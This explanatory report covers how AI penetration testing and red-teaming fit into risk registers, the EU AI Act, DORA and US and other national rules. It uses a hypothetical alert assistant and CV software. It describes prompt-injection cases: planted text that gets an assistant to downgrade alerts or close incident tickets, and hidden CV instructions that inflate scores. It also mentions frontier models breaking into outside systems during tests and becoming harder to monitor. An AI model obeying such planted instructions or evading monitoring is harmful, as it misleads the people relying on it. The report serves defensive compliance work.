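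A penetration test report is one possible form of evidence that a control works. But if ordinary software rejects every downgrade that lacks a recorded approval, a careful reading of that code might be better evidence than 300 attacks. Code review helps much less with a claim such as "the assistant ignores instructions in web pages", because that depends on how the model behaves, and the natural way to check is to attack it. An auditor therefore has the strongest case for requesting a penetration test where the company relies on the model to enforce its own restrictions, which Software Secured advises companies not to do.

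The auditor could therefore object that the company has no evidence for a safeguard it relies on. The auditor couldn't object just because the company didn't buy a penetration test, unless the company's own plans had promised one. How hard an auditor pushes will depend partly on how well they understand AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, addresses auditors' understanding of AI.

Josh Tomkiel, who helps run penetration testing at Schellman, goes further in *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification* (2026), writing that certification shows that a company has processes and "penetration testing proves those processes work effectively". A test can reveal a good deal about one safeguard, but it can't show whether the company trains its staff or assesses the assistant's effects on the public, which are also part of the management system. Software Secured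 is more careful and marks which controls a test can't help with.

ISO/IEC 23894, a companion document on managing AI risk, adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. It covers how an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates, treats and monitors its risks, and test results would be useful for most of those steps. But it contains only recommendations, so an auditor can't certify an organisation against it.

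### The European draft

At the European Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing their own standard, prEN 18228, to support the EU AI Act. They circulated a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May, with a warning on the cover not to call it a European Standard yet.

The draft has a clause on testing that covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and reporting. Its definition of testing is broad enough to include both accuracy checks and attacks. Penetration testing doesn't appear in the clause headings or in the definitions of testing terms, but the draft states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, which gives a provider a reason to think about attackers.

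Providers must set objective criteria for the risks they will accept, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two providers could both follow the draft, run the same attack, get the same 2% success rate and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

The draft also covers a narrower set of harms than a company's own risk register. It deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". For example, the draft covers the risk that the alert assistant overlooks a break-in at a hospital and patients can't get treatment, but not the business risk that the assistant overlooks one at a shop and the shop loses money. A company that sells the assistant might therefore need to record the same finding in both its own register and the product's risk management file.

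### From finding to signature

The company first enters the finding in its risk register. The entry should keep the report's description of the attacker and the consequences of an attack, because "Prompt injection, medium" would give people outside the security team too little information to question it. The entry also includes the version tested, a link to the report and the name of the person responsible for the risk. To find the relevant controls, the company could use the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The crosswalk matches 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks.

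Next comes likelihood. The testers measured a 2% chance of success per attempt, but a register usually needs the chance of harm per year. To get from one to the other, the company has to estimate how many intruders will try this and how often. Suppose it expects one such intruder a year, who makes ten attempts. (These figures are invented too, and treat attempts as independent, which they rarely are.) The chance of at least one success in the year is:

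1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

With five such intruders a year, it would be 64%. The testers can't supply the number of intruders, which has to come from incident records, intelligence about attackers or guesswork. In this example, the guess matters more than the test's margin of error, which only changes the 18% to between 9% and 36%.

Then the company estimates severity. If an undetected break-in would cost about $2 million, an 18% chance of one amounts to an average loss of roughly $370,000 a year, though the company would lose nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), putting technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms lets executives weigh them against other kinds of risk.

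NIST's framework gives four possible responses:

- **Mitigate:** require an analyst to confirm every downgrade.
- **Transfer:** buy insurance, which would pay for some of the damage but wouldn't stop the intruder.
- **Avoid:** take away the assistant's power to change severity levels, or stop using it.
- **Accept:** leave things as they are.

The company chooses to require confirmation, and all 300 attempts in the retest fail. The success rate could still be about 1%, which would make the yearly chance of a missed break-in nearly 10%. If the board's tolerance is 5%, the company cannot yet show that the residual risk is within it. To show that, the testers would need about 585 consecutive failed attempts, almost twice as many as they made. The company can pay for more testing, restrict the assistant further, or ask somebody to accept the risk.

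The person who accepts the remaining risk should be named and have authority over the budget and the consequences. The testers have neither, and a product manager with a launch date has the wrong incentives. NIST's framework makes executive leadership responsible for such decisions. If the chief operating officer accepts the risk, for example, the risk register records the officer's name, the date, the evidence and when the acceptance expires. If a committee accepts it, there may be nobody to answer for the decision later. If the company sells the assistant, it should also document the remaining risk to its customers.

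The entry also needs a trigger for the next test, such as a change of model or a new tool permission. Software Secured, which gains work from more frequent testing, advises against testing only once a year. The advice is sound, because a yearly test could leave a risky change unexamined for months. New attacks are also a reason to retest, even when the company has changed nothing. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. So the company might let the acceptance expire after a year, or sooner if the assistant changes or somebody publishes an attack that works on similar assistants.

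### How findings get lost

Suppose instead that the testers email their report to the engineer who hired them. The engineer adds a filter for the planted phrase and files the report. Nine months later, another team gives the assistant permission to close tickets. Nobody on that team knows that planted text once worked, so they don't ask for a new test. An intruder who rewords the text can now get the assistant to close the ticket for the incident.

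The executives don't know about the problem either. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how organisations can combine the risk registers for individual systems into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. If nobody enters a finding in the system's register, it can't reach that profile, and the executives will probably spend the money on a risk that did. The company has paid for a good test and can show an auditor the report, but it has done little to manage the risk.

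A finding can be misleading in the risk register if someone copies its probability without checking whether it is per attempt or per year. Many companies plot risks on a chart with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and colour the squares from green to red. Suppose a company's chart labels anything below 5% a year as "rare", and somebody copies in the 2% from the report. The finding lands in a yellow square. But the 2% was the chance per attempt, and the yearly chance was 18%, or 64% with five intruders. Either yearly figure might have put the finding in a red square.

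Even with the units corrected, the square can't show the attacker's access, the number of attempts or the age of the test. It also can't show that a determined team might do far better with new attacks. If the board likes colours, the company can keep them and print the evidence alongside, such as "6 of 300 attempts, outsider with no login, tested in March". A director can then at least ask what has changed since March.

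## What does European Union AI law require?

Unlike NIST's framework, the EU AI Act is a law, so a company that violates it risks a fine. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to test them and make them resistant to attack. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, the Act's term for deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The provisions that create these duties do not contain the words "penetration test".

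### Who has to test what

The Act's main product requirements apply to two groups of systems. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. The second is AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery.

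The alert assistant doesn't obviously belong to either group, so its maker may have none of these duties. The recruiter's CV-scoring software belongs to one of them, so its maker has to consider attackers such as a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV.

The testing duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The employer that uses the software is a deployer and has separate duties, such as following the provider's instructions and having people oversee the system. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These duties don't require the employer to test the software by attacking it, but an employer that puts its own name on the product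 or substantially modifies it becomes a provider and takes on the testing duties too.

### Five named threats

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Paragraph 5 lists five threats that the provider's safeguards must address "where appropriate".

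| Threat named in Article 15(5) | What it could mean for the CV software |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips mislabelled CVs into the training data |
| Model poisoning | The maker builds on a downloaded model that somebody has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | A candidate words a CV so that the model scores it too highly |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider extracts other candidates' details |
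| Model flaws | The model has a weakness that an attacker could use |

The last item is a weakness rather than an attack, and prompt injection isn't listed. The hidden line in the CV could still count as model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Even if it doesn't, the general rule covers it, because the candidate has changed the output by exploiting a vulnerability. A provider might object that the candidate isn't "unauthorised", because the employer invited them to send a CV. That objection seems weak, since permission to submit a CV doesn't include permission to give the model instructions.

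The wording also avoids a problem with Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition, which would count a lie on a loan application as penetration. A candidate who merely invents a degree hasn't exploited a vulnerability in the system.

Article 15 covers attacks and accidents in separate paragraphs. The one on accidents requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, which can cause confusion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these researchers study unwanted changes in a model's outputs whether or not an adversary caused them. A data science team could therefore submit a long robustness report on blurry scans and unusual fonts without having tried any attacks.

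### The duty to test

Article 15 describes how a high-risk system must perform, and *Article 9*, on the same European Commission site, requires providers to test it. The testing must identify the most suitable risk management measures and ensure that the system meets all the requirements in Article 9's section of the Act, which includes Article 15. A provider that tests only for accuracy therefore hasn't checked everything the law requires. Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the system was tested.

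Testing can happen at any point in development but must happen before the system goes on sale. The provider has to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, which suits attacks that work on some attempts and fail on others. For example, the provider of the CV software might allow hidden instructions to raise a candidate's score in no more than 1% of attempts. About 300 failed attacks in a row would support a claim that the software meets that threshold, at the usual 95% confidence level. The Act doesn't set the threshold, the number of attempts or the skill of the attackers, so a provider could choose a lenient threshold and weak attacks. It would then have to defend those choices as appropriate to the system's purpose.

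The provider must also reduce the residual risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", though Article 9 doesn't specify who judges. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This includes prompt injection, which may never be fully fixable but can be mitigated. For example, the provider could strip invisible text from CVs before the model processes them, or have a recruiter review unexpected scores.

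The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of each system's technical file. The provider must include its testing procedures, metrics and test logs, along with "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". If the provider commissions a penetration test to meet Article 9, the file presumably has to include the report, with any unfavorable findings. The entry on security reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place". Small and mid-sized companies can give the information in a simplified form.

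### What follows from the missing words

A provider can comply with the law without buying a penetration test. It may have its own staff do the testing, or use other evidence where that works better. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the case for a test is strongest where the provider relies on the model itself to ignore instructions in CVs.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) reaches a similar result. It breaks the Act's requirements into practical checks, and one of those under Article 15 is whether the provider has carried out red teaming to uncover vulnerabilities. The check comes from an auditors' manual and earlier research, and the paper describes its mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. A testing firm that cites Article 15 as a legal requirement for penetration testing therefore overstates what the article requires.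 The firm could accurately claim that the Act requires tests covering resistance to attack, and that a penetration test is often a sensible way to do them.

Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), adds this option to the AI Act. Its preamble limits it to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. On that reading, a company that has shown only that its servers and updates are secure hasn't dealt with poisoned data or hostile CVs.

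### A ban that depends on resisting misuse

Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, whether or not they are high-risk. It also covers any other system whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and reproducibly get such material from it without significant technical modification. The ban may be the strongest reason to attack an image generator before selling it, although it has attracted little notice as a testing rule.

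Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider would struggle to show this without trying to get around the safeguards itself.

Testers also face a legal problem, because a successful attack could produce illegal images. According to the preamble, the ban on child abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. A testing firm would be wise to confirm that its country provides this defence before it starts testing.

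### Adversarial testing of the largest models

The Act's explicit duty to conduct adversarial testing applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities could seriously affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and whose effects could spread through the many products built on them. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay.

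This differs from a penetration test because the provider's aim is to find and reduce systemic risks, and an attacker needn't be involved. For example, it is a relevant finding if testers get a model to give useful help with a biological weapon. Making one travel company's chatbot book the wrong flight probably wouldn't count, though a technique that hijacked thousands of products built on the same model might.

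Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which would include preventing theft of the model. This is much closer to a penetration tester's ordinary work, but the cybersecurity requirement doesn't mention testing.

The provider must describe its adversarial testing in its technical documentation. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", so these documentation rules allow testing by the provider's own staff.

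The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets further requirements for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models in addition to their own staff, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. The chapter also calls for red teaming of the security around the model and, where necessary, security reviews by outsiders. Signatories must also divide responsibility for the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must receive enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job.

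Signing the code is voluntary. Article 55 lets providers use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and providers that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way. The code offers less legal protection than a harmonised standard because following it doesn't create a presumption that the provider has complied with the law.

These duties rarely apply to a company that builds a product on someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning a model doesn't automatically make a company responsible as its provider. But the CV software's maker can't use the model provider's tests to prove that it complies with Article 15, because those tests didn't include the maker's instructions, documents or way of handling CVs. The maker may need the model provider's help to run its own tests. The Act requires the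 two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes for showing that a high-risk system complies: internal control, in which the provider checks its own work, and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics currently involves notified bodies. The CV software's maker can therefore choose the attacks, set the threshold, judge the result and sign the report, and no outsider has to read it before the software goes on sale. Makers of regulated products follow the procedure that already applies to their product, which may involve a notified body.

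After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can ask to see the technical file. The AI Office supervises the system instead if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public functions. For example, the AI Office would supervise CV software that OpenAI sold based on its own model, while a national authority would supervise similar software that a start-up sold based on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to the system and appoint outside experts.

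A provider of a high-risk system that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and mid-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The maximum for selling a banned system is €35 million or 7%. Providers of general-purpose models also face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a site that sells compliance documents. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover when a company whose AI system it supervises won't cooperate or correct a breach.

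### The new dates

Most of these requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for those systems but left the wording of Articles 9, 15 and 55 unchanged. The Official Journal says the Council of the EU adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026, though some accounts say 29 May. It was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

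| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including adversarial testing |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate abusive intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 15 for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 9 and 15 for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

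Some product makers may never deal with Article 15 directly. The amendment moved machinery to its own sectoral law, which the Commission must update with matching AI requirements. The Commission can also relax specific duties where another product law gives equal protection.

Systems already on the market get a further concession. If the CV software's maker sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This concession is reasonable for a machine whose risks stay much the same, but less reasonable for protection against attackers, who can invent new techniques while the software stays the same.

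### Working without standards

The EU gave missing standards as a main reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, EN 18286, on quality management. It can help a provider organise its work, but it doesn't explain how to run a penetration test on a CV scorer. The most relevant standard for that, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, was still a draft.

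A provider must comply with the law even if no harmonised standard exists. Under Annex IV, it has to describe in detail the solutions it adopted and list any other standards it used. It could cite NIST's guidance or a testing firm's method, but neither would give it a presumption of compliance. The provider and the authority might disagree about whether, for example, 300 test attacks were enough, with no agreed standard to settle the matter.

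The lack of standards can also affect who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside "notified body" if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or official common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Until those exist, it may have to pay for an outside assessment.

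The case for the delay is that companies needed more time. According to the regulation's preamble, many countries were also late in setting up their authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the changes for not going far enough, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay only gives Brussels more time.

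The delay may also weaken the pressure to test. A security chief who told the board that the law would require attack tests by August 2026 now has to explain why the company should pay for them 16 months early. Some boards will wait, and the concession for existing products gives them a reason to release software before the deadline instead of testing it.

Both readings have some merit. Providers will find it hard to prepare for a formal assessment while the standard is unfinished and no assessor has been appointed. But a provider needs neither to test its own software with 300 hostile CVs, so the argument for more time is much stronger for the formal assessment than for the testing.

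### What the Commission has asked since July

The delay didn't apply to general-purpose models. In May 2026, the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

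Before that date, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. Its officials can seek technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

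In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Borak called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

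By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are requests for information, an early step in enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Commission to evaluate models itself, impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

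## What do other governments and financial regulators require?

A US federal rule required AI companies to report the results of adversarial tests, but it lasted less than 15 months. Several state laws have replaced it, along with a voluntary federal programme that tests something else. The strictest penetration-testing rule that can apply to an AI system is in European financial law, and it covers banks' computer systems whether or not they contain AI.

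### A short-lived federal duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defines AI red teaming as any organised attempt to find weaknesses in an AI system by testing it (Federal Register, 2023). The weaknesses could include discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour or ways to misuse the system. The definition therefore covers AI penetration testing, as well as a lot of testing that doesn't involve an attacker.

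The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

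Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four concern what a model could do to the world rather than whether an outsider could hijack it. Companies also had to describe how they protected their models from theft, but didn't have to test that protection.

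The order required companies to report red-team results, and the interim rule covered only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". Read literally, a company that had done no tests had nothing to report, though the Commerce Department would probably have asked why. IAPP's overview, written while the order was in force, describes a stronger requirement for developers to red-team their systems and submit the results.

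The duty also came from an executive order, which a president can revoke without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rescinded the order with another executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Testing what a model can do to others

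Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

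Officials use this kind of capability test to find out what a model can do to others, such as whether it could break into a hospital's network. Penetration testers instead attack the AI system themselves to find out, for example, whether an outsider could make the hospital's own AI assistant reveal patient records.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because its skill at hacking doesn't determine whether it obeys instructions planted in a web page. A company that builds a product on a model therefore learns very little about the product's security from the government's assessment. The assessment could still help the company estimate how bad a hijacking would be, since a hijacker can use the agent's skills. But the process is classified, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so many customers may never see one.

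In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed its framework for testing AI models by the deadline and was discussing the next steps. The White House still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models it covered.

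The Congressional Research Service says the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System", which suggests that developers may not be entirely free to decline. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that saw this may be reluctant to refuse a voluntary test. But companies can't plan for this kind of pressure as they would for a published rule, and few boards will approve a testing budget based on a document they can't read.

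Congress could make testing mandatory. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. As of July 2026, both were still proposals.

### What the state laws say

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 does not require companies to conduct adversarial testing, but testing can help them qualify for a legal defence. The act as signed offers this defence to a company that discovers and fixes its own violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, user feedback or an internal review, as long as the company also follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. IAPP describes the act more broadly, saying that companies can comply by showing that they engaged in "adversarial testing or red teaming".

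The act also addresses discrimination by high-risk systems. For the maker of the CV-scoring software, the most useful test under the act would be to check whether the software scores equally qualified groups differently, which an attack with hidden instructions would rarely reveal.

Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the act from February to June 2026. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging it in court, and the Justice Department had intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anyone hoping to use the defence should check the act's current text rather than a summary from 2024.

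California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so tricking a shop's chatbot into giving refunds falls far below the threshold.

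SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, but they must follow the frameworks they publish or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises a red-team exercise before every release is then legally required to run one, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law is aimed at companies that build products on someone else's model. Pillsbury also reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If it passes, companies that planned around one state's rules may have to revise their plans.

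### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has relied mainly on guidance. IAPP describes a voluntary government code that suggests developers red-team their models, preferably with independent outside testers. The code has since become the basis of a European technical standard. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to plan for attacks that use advanced AI. Their joint statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), said the hacking abilities of current models exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve". Banks have good reason to heed this warning, but it doesn't instruct them to penetration-test their own AI systems.

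Singapore's financial regulator goes further on conventional testing. Its 2021 technology risk guidelines tell financial institutions to run penetration tests at least once a year on systems directly accessible from the internet. An AI assistant on a bank's public website would presumably count. The guidelines aren't law, but the regulator considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing AI.

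China has binding rules on AI testing, but they don't mention red teaming by name. According to IAPP, China's rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media) require companies to periodically examine and test their algorithms, and a separate document requires developers of generative AI to run safety tests for prohibited content. IAPP thinks compliance likely requires some form of adversarial testing. This is plausible because users will try to get around a content filter, but a developer could also test for prohibited content with thousands of straightforward questions, which would show little about how the system responds to an attacker.

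### Yearly tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. The act, published on EUR-Lex, requires all but the smallest firms to carry out appropriate tests at least once a year on every computer system that supports a "critical or important function", such as making payments. The testers must be independent, but they can be employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest. The firm must then fix any weaknesses the testers find and check that the fixes are complete.

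DORA requires a yearly test, but its wording doesn't require that to be a penetration test. It introduces the possible tests with "such as", and the list includes penetration testing, vulnerability scans, source code reviews, physical security reviews and even questionnaires. A supervisor could still object if a large bank tested its payment system with a questionnaire, because the choice of test has to reflect the risk and the importance of the system.

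### Three months of attacks on live systems

DORA has a much stricter rule for firms whose failure could damage the wider financial system. They must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. A supervisor can ask for more or fewer tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must do this test. It covers banks of global or national systemic importance, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, the clearing houses and depositories that handle securities trades, and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authorities can excuse any of these firms if its risk doesn't justify the test, and they can add others, including crypto companies.

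An outside intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks studying who would attack the company and how. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the test, which its members refer to by a code name, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intruder. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Afterward, both sides replay the attack together.

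The company sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, and the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. A bank could receive this attestation even if it failed to stop any of the attacks.

The rules also require an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years' experience each. Between them they must have worked on five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use external testers every three tests.

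The required skills include social engineering, physical break-ins and writing exploits, but not machine learning. As with NIST's control CA-8, a team could satisfy the rules without knowing how to attack a model.

### When an AI system falls in scope

Whether DORA applies to an AI system depends on what the system does. If a bank relies on the alert assistant to protect its payment network, the assistant arguably supports a critical function and belongs in the yearly tests, unlike a chatbot that helps staff book meeting rooms.

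For a threat-led test, the company identifies the systems behind its critical functions, including those that suppliers run, and proposes which functions to test. The authorities then validate the scope. But an AI system can be in scope without being attacked, because the testers work towards agreed objectives, called "flags", by routes that a real attacker might choose. If a phishing email gets them into the payment network, they have no particular reason to try an AI assistant that is also in scope. The company would then have an attestation that covered the critical function that the assistant supports, but no evidence about prompt injection.

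The bank could avoid this by choosing a flag that depends on the AI, such as getting the assistant to downgrade a serious alert. DORA doesn't require such a flag, so somebody at the bank or the authority has to think of it.

AI suppliers may also have to take part in threat-led tests. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that DORA imposes this and other extra contractual obligations when a supplier's service supports a critical function. A model developer with hundreds of bank customers would presumably not want each bank to attack its live systems separately. DORA allows several banks to share one pooled test where individual tests could harm the supplier's other customers or the confidentiality of their data.

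The German financial supervisor, BaFin, has come closest to asking for AI penetration testing by name. QA Financial's *Europe’s AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin pointed to simulated poisoning and evasion attacks, and to penetration tests for AI-specific weaknesses. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding, but also says that AI systems "must" be included in a firm's existing testing arrangements. These statements are consistent because the guidance explains how BaFin interprets DORA, which is binding. A German bank that does not test its models with attacks would therefore need a good explanation of why its other tests are enough.

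### The June warning and the October deadline

In 2026, European supervisors turned their attention to attackers who use AI. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

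The European Systemic Risk Board's formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, is dated 25 June 2026. Software makers usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the most capable models can do it in minutes or hours. Banks could soon have to choose between leaving flaws unfixed and installing fixes they haven't properly tested, which might crash their systems.

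The board mentions threat-led penetration testing only in a footnote, as an example of an existing testing framework. It also says that financial institutions find it hard to know where they are using AI, since it appears in customer interfaces, internal agents and suppliers' products. This may be the most relevant point for AI testing, because a bank's security team can't include an assistant in a test if it doesn't know the assistant exists.

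On 7 July, the day the board published its warning, Buch (2026) wrote to the chief executives of the banks under the ECB's direct supervision. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October 2026. The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, along with longer-term work such as replacing old technology. To give banks time for this, the ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February. The letter mentions resilience testing and crisis exercises, but not penetration testing.

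On 31 July, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets in the EU, warned in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that yearly penetration tests may no longer be sufficient, because AI-driven attackers can work continuously and exploit the gaps between checks. The paper suggests more frequent scans and tests, moving towards continuous monitoring where possible, but it does so in an annex that expressly adds no new requirements.

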